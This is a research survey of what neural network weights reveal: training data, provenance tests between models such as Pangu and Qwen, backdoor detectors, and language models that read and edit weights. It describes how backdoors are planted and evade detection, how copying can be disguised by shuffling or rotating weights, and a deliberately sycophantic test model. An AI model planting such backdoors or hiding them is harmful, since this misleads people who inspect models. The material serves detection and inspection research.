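The presence of a topic in the training data is the easiest thing to establish. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained could usually identify a tuned model's hidden topic. *Diff Mining* (2026) requires only the models' outputs. It runs the base and tuned models on the same texts, subtracts their scores for each possible next token and ranks the tokens that tuning made more likely. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that if a language model interprets the evidence, a correct answer may come from its general knowledge of public datasets.

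Researchers can also find odd tokens from a model's outputs, without access to its weights. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search in which DeepSeek's models were asked to repeat strings from their vocabulary. The models mistook the token "Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression, which suggests that the token was rare in training but doesn't show how rare.

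The weights are slightly better for estimating how much of each category the training data contained, since WARP had a lower average error than membership inference. Both methods can measure only categories on a list chosen in advance.

Specific documents are the hardest to identify, and the best evidence for them comes from model outputs. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a way to recover passages of narrow fine-tuning data word for word by exaggerating the difference between the base and tuned models' predictions as the tuned model generates text. The method requires both models' output probabilities but not their weights.

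Detecting pretraining data works much better on some kinds of text than on others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compares several detection methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters. On the largest model, the method that did best on GitHub code scored 66.0 there, but only 12.3 on Wikipedia and 7.7 on medical papers. It would therefore be much easier to prove that a developer had trained a model on someone's code than on their encyclopaedia article.

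## Can weights show that one model was built from another?

Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name the model they were built from, so someone who wants to check a licence or trace an inherited flaw may have to identify a model's parent from its weights. This is easier than recovering the model's training data, because the weights of separately trained models are arranged differently and further training rarely changes the arrangement.

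### Why the origin stays visible

A model's weights start as random numbers, and a neuron's eventual role depends partly on those starting values. Two models can therefore learn the same thing in different neurons. Swapping those neurons within a model would leave its predictions unchanged, so later training doesn't favor a different order.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) extends this argument to rotations. If rotating the weights leaves every output the same, the gradient of the training loss is zero in that direction, so training doesn't change that part of the starting arrangement. The argument is exact only for some training algorithms and holds approximately for AdamW, a very common one.

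They tested this by training four models with 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. Their method linked models only when they shared a seed, whether or not the training data was the same.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test is the cosine similarity between two models' flattened weights. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six fine-tuned versions, which scored 0.93–0.99, and with six models they list as unrelated, which scored 0.01–0.27. The score was still 0.78 after they set 70% of the weights to zero, a form of compression called pruning.

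But this test is easy to defeat. Shuffling the feed-forward neurons cut the similarity to 0.00, and rescaling pairs of matrices so that the changes cancelled out also lowered it. Direct comparison therefore works well when developers have not tried to disguise a model's origin. It also requires matrices of the same size, which rules out many pairs of models.

### How an independence test works

A similarity score doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) address this with a statistical test of whether they can rule out the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random weights.

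Under that assumption, neuron 5,000 in one model has no special connection to neuron 5,000 in the other. The researchers can shuffle the first model's neurons, moving each neuron's weights together, and the result is just as likely a model as the original. They measure the similarity between the two models, then measure it again after each of T random shuffles. Apart from ties, which they break at random, the p-value is

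$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score higher than the original}}{T+1}$$

Suppose researchers try 999 shuffles. If 49 of them score higher than the original order, the p-value is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If none does, it is 0.001, which is strong evidence that the original order's score is not due to chance. The p-value is the chance that independent models would match at least this well, not the probability that the two models are independent.

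The calculation is exact if the first model's training treated all the neurons in a layer alike. Ordinary training does this, though a learning rate that depended on a neuron's position would not. The test assumes nothing about how the second model was trained, so a developer checking a suspected copy of its own model can rely on a low p-value without trusting whoever made the copy. A high p-value is less informative, because the other developer could have shuffled the neurons to hide the connection.

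Getting a very small p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles. A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the pairs keep the original order. In related models, most neurons pair with the neuron in the same position.

Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Llama-2-70B.

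### Matching the parts first

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to catch a developer who shuffles neurons. It matches neurons by their activations, then measures how similar the matched parts are. It works on models with different architectures and can identify which layers they share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

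This version no longer guarantees exact p-values, but on 141 pairs of independent models its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be when there is no connection. The result was almost zero for every related pair tested, including those where whole layers had been retrained from scratch to imitate someone hiding a copy.

Zhang and Goldstein start with the embedding instead, since its rows belong to known tokens. They take the tokens that both models share and find the rotation that best turns one model's rows into the other's. If the models are related, this rotation should be close to a simple reordering of the entries in each row, or to no change at all. For rows with n entries, the agreement score c is n for a perfect match, and the p-value is roughly

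$$\ln p \approx \ln(n!) - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

The term n! is the number of possible reorderings. It corrects for the search picking the best of them, which will match slightly even when the models are unrelated.

In one experiment, researchers deleted the embedding of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained the model with a different tokenizer. Each row of the embedding has 896 entries, and ln(896!) is about 5,199, so the test statistic c must exceed about 102 for the result to be significant. After 1.6 billion tokens of retraining, c was 94.5, which was not significant. After 3.3 billion, it was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, because the rest of the network had pushed the new embedding back towards the old arrangement.

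The method also classified every case correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for tests of this kind. Much simpler fingerprints had accuracies above 99%, so the benchmark doesn't separate the better methods well. The tiny p-values shouldn't be taken literally, because their calculation relies on the assumption that the rotation between unrelated models is completely random. The researchers prove this only for randomly initialized embeddings, not for ones trained with AdamW.

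Someone could also evade the embedding test by applying an arbitrary rotation throughout the model, because the result would no longer resemble a reordering. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape detection. Adding random noise is less effective, since enough noise to reduce two models to near-chance accuracy on a knowledge test barely lowered the agreement score.

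### Comparing spectra

Reordering a matrix's neurons or rescaling the whole matrix doesn't change its tail exponent, so exponents can be compared between models without matching neurons. For each of the seven kinds of matrix in a block, Zhang and colleagues rank the layers by exponent and measure how well the two models' rankings agree. They average this agreement over the seven kinds to get the similarity score.

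They used this score to assign each of 128 derived models to one of eight base models: three generations of Llama, two versions of Mistral-7B, two of OpenLLaMA, and Qwen-1.5-7B. The assignments were correct for 126 models (98.44%). The mistakes were mostly between the two versions of Mistral.

The scores themselves are less clear-cut. The first table row compares Llama-2-7B with its fine-tuned versions, and the EvoLLM-JP row compares that merged model with the three models its developers combined.

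| Comparison | Listed as | Tail exponents | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and six fine-tuned versions | Related | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-1-7B | Unrelated | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B and copies with 30% or 50% pruned | Related | 0.89 | 0.99, 0.90 |
| EvoLLM-JP and its three source models | Related | 0.80–0.87 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Unrelated | 0.77 | 0.27 |
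| Llama-2-7B and four other models | Unrelated | 0.60–0.72 | 0.01–0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B and a copy with 70% pruned | Related | 0.40 | 0.78 |

No cutoff separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones. A cutoff of 0.95 would accept the fine-tuned models but reject the merged model's sources and all the pruned copies. A cutoff of 0.80 would accept the sources but also link Llama-1 to Llama-2, whose cosine similarity of 0.01 suggests that they don't share weights. Meta made both, so similar training choices may explain why their exponents vary from layer to layer in nearly the same way.

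#### Why choosing a parent is easier

Classification can be highly accurate despite this overlap because the true base only has to score higher than the other seven. A derived model could score 0.85 with its true base and be classified correctly if the other bases all scored below 0.80, even though a different model might score 0.85 with a base it wasn't built from.

The method always picks one of the eight bases, even for a model that came from none of them. If Llama-1 were missing from the list, the method would probably match a model built from it to Llama-2 with a high score. The 98.44% therefore measures how well the method identifies the parent of a model known to have one on the list. Supporting an accusation of copying is harder because it requires establishing whether the model has a parent at all.

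Searching a large collection also raises the risk of false matches. If someone compares an independent model with 1,000 possible parents and counts any p-value below 0.001 as a match, they should expect about one false match.

#### Length and direction

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, August 2026) uses a second spectral method, a score called Trace, to try to distinguish degrees of relationship between models. Trace measures how closely the lengths of two models' weight matrices, which can be calculated from their singular values, rise and fall together from layer to layer.

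All the pairs that shared a base model scored at least 0.997. Pairs from the same series but of different sizes scored 0.45–0.93, and pairs from different developers scored 0.03–0.62. The gap between 0.93 and 0.997 makes Trace good at recognising ordinary fine-tuning, but it is less reliable for more distant relationships. For example, Llama-2-7B scored 0.45 with Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same series, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.62 with Mistral-7B, which a different company trained.

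Chen and colleagues add a second measure for models that share a base. It compares the directions in which each matrix produces its strongest outputs, focusing on those that changed most. This score was 0.976 when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a set of instructions and 0.889 when they used the full set, while Trace stayed near 1. The second measure could help estimate how heavily someone tuned a model, though compression also lowers it. Storing Qwen2.5-7B with four bits per weight reduced it to 0.357.

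### Which tests survive which changes

| Test | Reordered neurons | Rescaled weights | Pruning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | Fails | Weakened | Survives, weaker at 70% | Survives |
| Matching neurons by activation | Survives | Survives | Survives in Llama 3.2 | |
| Aligning embeddings | Survives | Survives a single factor | Survives in Llama 3.2 | |
| Tail exponents | Survives | Survives a single factor per matrix | Survives to 50%, fails at 70% | Weakened |
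| Trace | Survives | Fails if factors differ by layer | Survives to 30%, the most tested | Survives |

Some of these entries follow from the arithmetic. Reordering a matrix doesn't change its length, so it can't affect Trace. Multiplying one layer's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves the attention scores unchanged but changes both matrices' lengths. If the factor varies between layers, the pattern that Trace relies on changes. Matching by cosine similarity ignores the size of each neuron's activations, so it avoids this problem.

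The merging results aren't directly comparable because EvoLLM-JP is a harder test. Trace survived a merge of two lightly tuned versions of the same mathematics model, whereas EvoLLM-JP's source models had been through more varied training.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro is a mixture of experts, while Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model. The group suggested that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a dense model's weights into a mixture of experts and continues training.

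In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices in every layer, which measures how widely the weights are spread. They then compared how these values changed from layer to layer across 12 models. Between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for attention outputs, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

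Yoon and colleagues also checked cases with a known history. Qwen's own upcycled model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, kept a pattern very similar to its dense parent's. Pangu's feed-forward matrices also resembled Qwen's. Huawei's technical report says Pangu trained on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues argue that even this much training did not erase the original pattern.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation that month, saying that it had not built the model by further training another company's.

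Later research both supports and weakens the accusers' case. Zhang and colleagues compared Pangu's tail exponents with those of six candidate parents. Qwen2.5-14B scored highest, at 0.91, two models derived from it scored 0.87 and 0.84, and the other three scored 0.30 or less. The gap is large, and the exponents measure a different property of the weights. But the researchers describe Pangu as derived from Qwen from the outset, so they were testing whether their method could find the expected parent rather than whether the accusation was true. Qwen2.5-14B's score is also just below the 0.92 between Llama-1 and Llama-2.

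Chen and colleagues calculated the same kind of score as the accusers for 27 pairs of models from different developers. Five pairs scored above 0.927, including Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. If these scores are comparable to Pangu's, a score like Pangu's can occur without any copying.

They may not be comparable, because Yoon and colleagues found much lower scores for most pairs. The newer figures also look inconsistent. When weights average about zero, a matrix's length is its standard deviation times a constant, so Trace and the accusers' score should almost agree on attention matrices. Yet for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B, Trace is 0.17 and the accusers' score is 0.93. Trace also includes the feed-forward matrices, but these would need an average correlation of about −0.84 to explain the whole gap. The two scores may therefore not have been calculated as their formulas suggest.

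The published similarities make a shared origin plausible but don't establish it. Each relies on a pattern with one number per layer for each kind of matrix, a tiny summary of a model with billions of weights. Matching individual neurons would be a much stronger test, since independent models shouldn't be expected to match at that level. Zhang and Goldstein, whose method can compare models neuron by neuron, still list Pangu as a model of "unclear origin".

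### Solar Open and GLM

In a similar dispute in January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage was accused of building its model Solar Open from the weights of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was based on the claim that Solar Open's normalisation vectors were too similar to GLM's to have any other explanation. Upstage disputed the accusation.

Normalisation vectors are poor evidence for this kind of claim. Developers usually start every entry at 1, and the entries often stay positive, so two of these vectors can point in nearly the same direction even if their entries don't vary in the same way. For example, [0.9, 1.1, 1.0] and [1.1, 0.9, 1.0] have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although the first vector is low where the second is high. Subtracting each vector's average leaves [−0.1, 0.1, 0] and [0.1, −0.1, 0], which have a correlation of −1.

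A high cosine similarity between normalisation vectors is therefore weak evidence that one model was built from another, unless unrelated models score clearly lower on the same measure. These vectors are also a tiny part of a model. Yoon and colleagues left them out of their own fingerprint because the vectors are easy to manipulate, so a low similarity wouldn't clear a developer either.

The large matrices and the developer's own records would provide better evidence. A series of checkpoints running from random weights to the finished model would make it unlikely that training started from another model's weights, especially if outsiders could reproduce some of the early training steps.

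When a model does reuse another's weights, the evidence can be very clear, as with Upstage's earlier SOLAR-10.7B. Its technical report says the model started from Mistral-7B. Zhang and Goldstein compared the two models' value matrices and recovered exactly how SOLAR was built, with the first 24 of Mistral's 32 layers followed by its last 24.

### What a match proves

A very small p-value from a valid test is strong evidence that two models' weights have a common origin. It doesn't show which came first, because the same match would appear if both descended from a third model. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet be used to tell which of several related models are closest, so an accuser would also need release dates or training records.

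The common origin could also be a set of random starting weights rather than a trained model. Two developers who used the same architecture, software and random seed could start from identical weights and then train separately. Their models would appear related under both p-value tests, which check whether the starting weights were independent. This is probably rare among large models, but an accuser should rule it out.

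These tests also miss copying that doesn't reuse weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent if they started from different random weights, even if one closely imitates the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, but its weights came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Trace gives it a score of 0.999 with that Qwen model, which reflects the source of its weights but doesn't show that it learned from R1.

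Whether reuse was wrong depends on the licence and on what the developer told people. Many open licences let anyone build on a model, sometimes only if they credit it. A match can disprove a developer's claim to have trained from scratch, but it can't show that the developer lacked permission.

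## Can weights be checked for hidden behaviour, and can a language model do the checking?

Tracing a model to its parent doesn't show whether someone added a harmful behaviour along the way. The hardest kind to find is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. An inspector would like to find the backdoor without guessing the trigger.

### Malicious code is a separate problem

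Sites that host models already scan uploads, but mostly for malicious code. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands on the computer that opens the file. A scanner can look for suspicious commands without any information about the model. The safetensors format avoids this danger because it stores only the tensors and a description of them.

A clean scan is no evidence about what a model has learned. A backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model learned, so it adds no commands to the file.

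### How well backdoor detectors work

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. In each round, teams built detectors and the US standards agency NIST tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included large language models. TrojAI's final report (2026) describes two main approaches, analysing the weights and searching for inputs that trigger the backdoor, and lists unsolved problems.

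Weight analysis usually means training a classifier on many models, some clean and some backdoored. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huster and colleagues that even simple linear classifiers can tell the two apart well for several kinds of models. But the classifier needs labelled examples, so to check Llama-3.1-8B, an inspector would first have to make many clean and backdoored versions of it. The classifier might still miss a new kind of backdoor, since a 2026 study by Pitzalis and colleagues, also cited in *Weight Oracles*, found that success on known attacks didn't carry over to unseen ones.

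*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which doesn't need labelled examples. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce memorised text, then looks for fragments that change its attention and output in unusual ways. The scanner requires the weights, but it uses them to run the model rather than inspecting them directly.

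The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is good performance on models of a realistic size, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves through narrow tuning, and a backdoor added during ordinary training could leave a fainter trace.

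### Some backdoors can't feasibly be detected

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no detector can work on every network. Let D be a program that inspects a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{clean})=1]\bigr|$$

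is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter, a number that works like the length of an encryption key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. If such a program flags 30% of clean models, it also flags almost exactly 30% of the backdoored ones, so its answer is worthless.

The theorem has two main parts, with different assumptions. One covers inspectors who can only run the model. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, anyone who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no such inspector can feasibly detect. Nor could the inspector feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ.

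The other part applies to inspectors with full access to the weights and training data, but only for certain simple networks. The main case is random Fourier features, a method that leaves the first layer random and trains only the last. The proof assumes that a particular problem about high-dimensional lattices is hard, and that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. A similar result covers a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

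Nobody has proved this stronger result for a transformer trained in the usual way, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in a Llama model would be undetectable. For transformers, Kabra and colleagues cite Draguns and colleagues (2024) on backdoors that no efficient method can activate without knowing the trigger. An inspector who searched for the trigger would fail, but might still notice something unusual in the weights.

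### A language model trained to read weights

Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to look for unusual weights in other models. They call the trained model a Weight Oracle. It receives each row of a small transformer's weight matrices as if the row were a token, along with a question such as whether the transformer has dead neurons.

Its training set contained about 4,400 small transformers. Many had one of ten deliberate but harmless defects, such as depending too heavily on one token, but none had a backdoor. In the test, the oracle answered 13 questions about each of 100 new models, half of them backdoored, and the researchers combined the answers into a suspicion score.

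The table compares the oracle with a hand-designed statistic based on the attention matrices. It gives each method's AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

| Type of backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the text | 0.93 | 0.89 |
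| Trained to evade statistical checks | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end of the text | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Faint | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The statistic does slightly better than the oracle on the type it suits but is useless on two others, while the oracle does reasonably well on all four. Small differences mean little, because each row includes only about a dozen backdoored models. In a separate test with only the first type, the oracle did better, scoring 0.93 to the statistic's 0.75.

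In that test, a threshold that caught 94% of backdoored models also flagged 20% of clean ones. If ten of 10,000 public models had a backdoor, the oracle would flag about nine of them and nearly 2,000 clean models, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false.

The oracle also doesn't seem to work out what a network computes. In an earlier experiment, Kabra and colleagues trained the same language model to predict a small transformer's outputs from its weights. When it had to calculate a whole feed-forward layer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a level it could reach by ignoring that layer's weights. It reached 99% only when ordinary code carried out the steps between the matrix multiplications. Starting the oracle from this trained model lowered its AUROC for detecting the four types of backdoor from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical signs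 that accompany backdoors, not the backdoors themselves.

### General-purpose models as readers

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model could read weights without special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming and argue that language models will soon optimise weights directly.

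In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises them for releasing complete logs but points out that some results rest on three or four correct answers. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made several attempts at most tasks. He also included ten untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them, and Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

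| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 shapes | Squares and triangles, not circles |
| Name a text model's training language | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find a text model's copying heads | Exact in all 3 models | Found in 15 of 15 attempts, often with extras |
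| Pick the sycophantic model from weights alone | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Repair a failing control network | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% and 0% → 86% |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500 | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |

The columns don't show which model is better, because Kundu trained new networks for every task but the last, and the two models often received different information.

#### Reading or recognising?

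Kundu's game-playing networks take the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory as input. To identify which game a network played, Claude looked for bytes with unusually large weights and compared them with published maps it recalled, which show which byte stores each object's position in each game. This method identified Pong in all five attempts and Breakout in four of five. Claude also identified Freeway in all five attempts, mainly from the network's strong tendency to move up. It never identified Ms. Pac-Man, because it found the important bytes but could not match them to any map it recalled.

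So Claude read the weights to find which inputs mattered, and relied on memory to say what they meant. Astra had different help, because each input to its game networks was a square on a grid, and the prompt stated what kind of object the input represented. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to plot the size of each square's weights. The plots show the player at the bottom of the screen in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man, and he argues that most people could name at least three of the four games from them.

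The answers still depended on the weights. Liu and Yang (2026) report in *Computation, not weight access* that re-runs by the Alan Turing Institute also identified the games, but that success fell to chance when the weights within each matrix were shuffled.

A language model may guess a familiar answer from a network's shape and ignore the rest of the network. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and padded their inputs and outputs so that the sizes wouldn't reveal the task. The first padding accidentally matched LunarLander, a popular task about landing a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. The second padding matched another published benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. It mentioned padding or unused inputs only in the other seven, and answered all seven correctly.

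*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a similar test on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos of vehicles and animals, as the training data, but gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Another network classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photos.

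Two changes to a CIFAR-10 network showed that Claude got some of its answers from the weights and assumed others. When the network's outputs were reordered, which didn't affect its accuracy, Claude still found which outputs belonged together. But it named them in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every pair of class names it interpreted was wrong. Shuffling the weights within each array reduced the network's accuracy to below chance, yet Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence instead of 90%. Claude could also do accurate arithmetic on individual layers, and it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Claude had only one attempt at most of these tests, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes it makes than of how often it makes them.

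#### Text models and sycophancy

Kundu's text models had about 7 million parameters each, and each was trained on Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English. He removed the embedding and output matrices, which would have linked the other weights to particular characters. Claude could analyse the remaining matrices with code but couldn't run the models.

Each model had one strong copying head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and copies what came next. Claude identified these heads from their query–key and value–output products, and its answers included the right one in all 15 attempts. It gave the language as "English" all 15 times. Claude had relevant evidence from its own measurements, in which the Python model appeared to use many more characters than the other two, but it explained the difference away.

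The test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is closer to a safety inspection. Kundu made three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M. In each pair, he trained one to give correct answers and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude received the weights of both and had to identify the sycophantic model.

Claude looked for heads that copy answer labels such as A or B, reasoning that a sycophantic model has to repeat the user's letter. This gave the right answer in all six attempts, two for each pair. But attempts on the same pair were very similar, so the result is closer to three correct guesses out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The heads that Claude picked out failed Kundu's check, which measured how much more they attended to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. The failed check doesn't refute Claude's claim, which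 was about what the heads copy, not where they attend.

When Claude could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it had written, it again picked the right model all six times, and the heads it named passed the check each time. Astra also succeeded on all three of its pairs once it could see attention patterns. Its failures without those patterns may have happened because it lacked the embedding and vocabulary. Kundu gave these to Claude, which needed them to find label-copying heads, but Takehi and colleagues' post doesn't make clear whether Astra had them.

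Both tests are also easier than inspecting an unknown model. Claude and Astra had been told what to look for and that exactly one of the two models was sycophantic. An inspector with a single downloaded model wouldn't know whether it had any hidden behaviour.

### Repairing and writing small networks

Astra repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. It changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in one reply, without testing the edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

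Kundu gave Claude two failing networks. One kept pushing a car straight up a hill that was too steep, when the car needed to swing back and forth to gain speed. Each of Claude's five edits raised the network's success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. The other network made a spacecraft hover without landing. With the best edit, the spacecraft landed between the flags 85.6% of the time.

Claude's diagnoses were correct, but nine of the ten edits replaced the network's strategy instead of correcting it. These edits switched off the trained neurons and used a few others to run a standard method Claude remembered. For the spacecraft, the method was a controller that comes with the simulator and on its own lands between the flags 80.3% of the time. Turning such a program into weights without running it is difficult but doesn't require understanding what the old weights did.

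Claude took the same approach when it wrote networks from scratch. To balance a pole on a cart, it used a formula from control theory and set all but six of the network's 4,610 weights to zero. The network never dropped the pole. Swinging a two-part pendulum upright is harder and has no well-known formula, and Claude's networks did worse on that task than one that had been trained briefly.

Takehi and colleagues report that Astra's networks for three small games beat networks trained by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps. After 500 million steps, the trained networks beat Astra's on two of the three games.

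Both models also wrote networks of about 1.5 million parameters that play Go on a small board. Claude's first attempt, which it wrote without seeing a game, won 85–94% of games against each of three trained opponents. These opponents were weak. A simple program that captures stones when it can and otherwise plays mostly at random won 42% of its games against the largest of them. After 50 rounds of practice, Astra's network won 55% of its practice games against a stronger opponent of the same size.

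### What the Qwen edit changed

The most widely reported result concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model that can reason at length before it answers. According to its model card, it sometimes gets stuck in loops. When Takehi and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Astra had 50 rounds to test the model on practice problems. It traced the loops to a direction that the feed-forward layers in blocks 15 and 19 add to the running vector. It then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score reached only 12.3% when Astra had 10 rounds and 14.1% when it had 25.

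In the game-naming test, Astra read a small network's weights as text. In the Qwen experiment, it wrote programs to analyse the weights and tested its edits by running the model. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Astra post's summary describes these two methods as if they were one.

Claude improved the same model in a different way. It left the middle of the network alone and changed the final scores for the next token. One change scaled the normalisation vector just before the output matrix, which multiplies every score by the same factor. The model chooses tokens according to

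$$p_i = \frac{e^{s z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s z_j/T}}$$

Here zᵢ is the original score for token i, s is the factor, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Only the ratio s/T matters, so reducing s has the same effect as raising T. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model chooses the first 97% of the time when s is 1 and T is 0.6. Reducing s to 0.6 lowers that to 88%, as would raising T to 1.0 instead.

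Claude also changed the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Kundu tested the scaling by itself to see how much of the gain came from temperature.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Original weights, temperature 0.6 | 6.7% |
| Original weights, temperature 1.0 | 19.6% |
| Scaling only | 20.9–22.1% |
| Claude's full edit, 10 rounds of practice | 51.4% |
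| Claude's full edit, 25 rounds | 55.2% |
| Claude's full edit, 50 rounds | 58.1% |

Scaling accounts for about 30% of the improvement in mathematics and nearly all of the improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the score rose from 22.2% to 54.2%. Anyone could have gotten the improvement from scaling by changing one setting. The 19.6% comes from an earlier check with one answer per problem, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other scores. These shares apply only to Claude's edits, since Astra's edit worked differently.

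The original weights could already solve many of the problems but rarely reached an answer, so neither edit seems to have taught the model mathematics. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen never hit the token limit in 256 attempts at four easy problems. Both teams also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Astra's edits raised Gemma's score from 6.8% to between 7.0% and 7.7%, and Claude's best attempt made no significant difference.

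### Does the checker need the weights?

Honnibal's objection raises the possibility that running code matters more than reading weights. Liu and Yang tested this by giving Astra the same kinds of networks in three ways: as weights in text with no tools, through a calculator containing the weights, or through a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

The networks predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Liu and Yang had planted an unusual relationship in some of the networks, for example a risk that started to rise once the result of a certain blood test passed 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network. A run counted as a success if the formula contained the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its true strength.

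| Access | 353 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 12 of 12 | 4 of 6 | |
| Calculator with the weights | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Astra succeeded in all 39 runs with a calculator, including those on networks of two intermediate sizes, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. Without tools, Astra wrote that it couldn't do the calculation it had planned for the larger networks, and instead described their behaviour around one typical patient.

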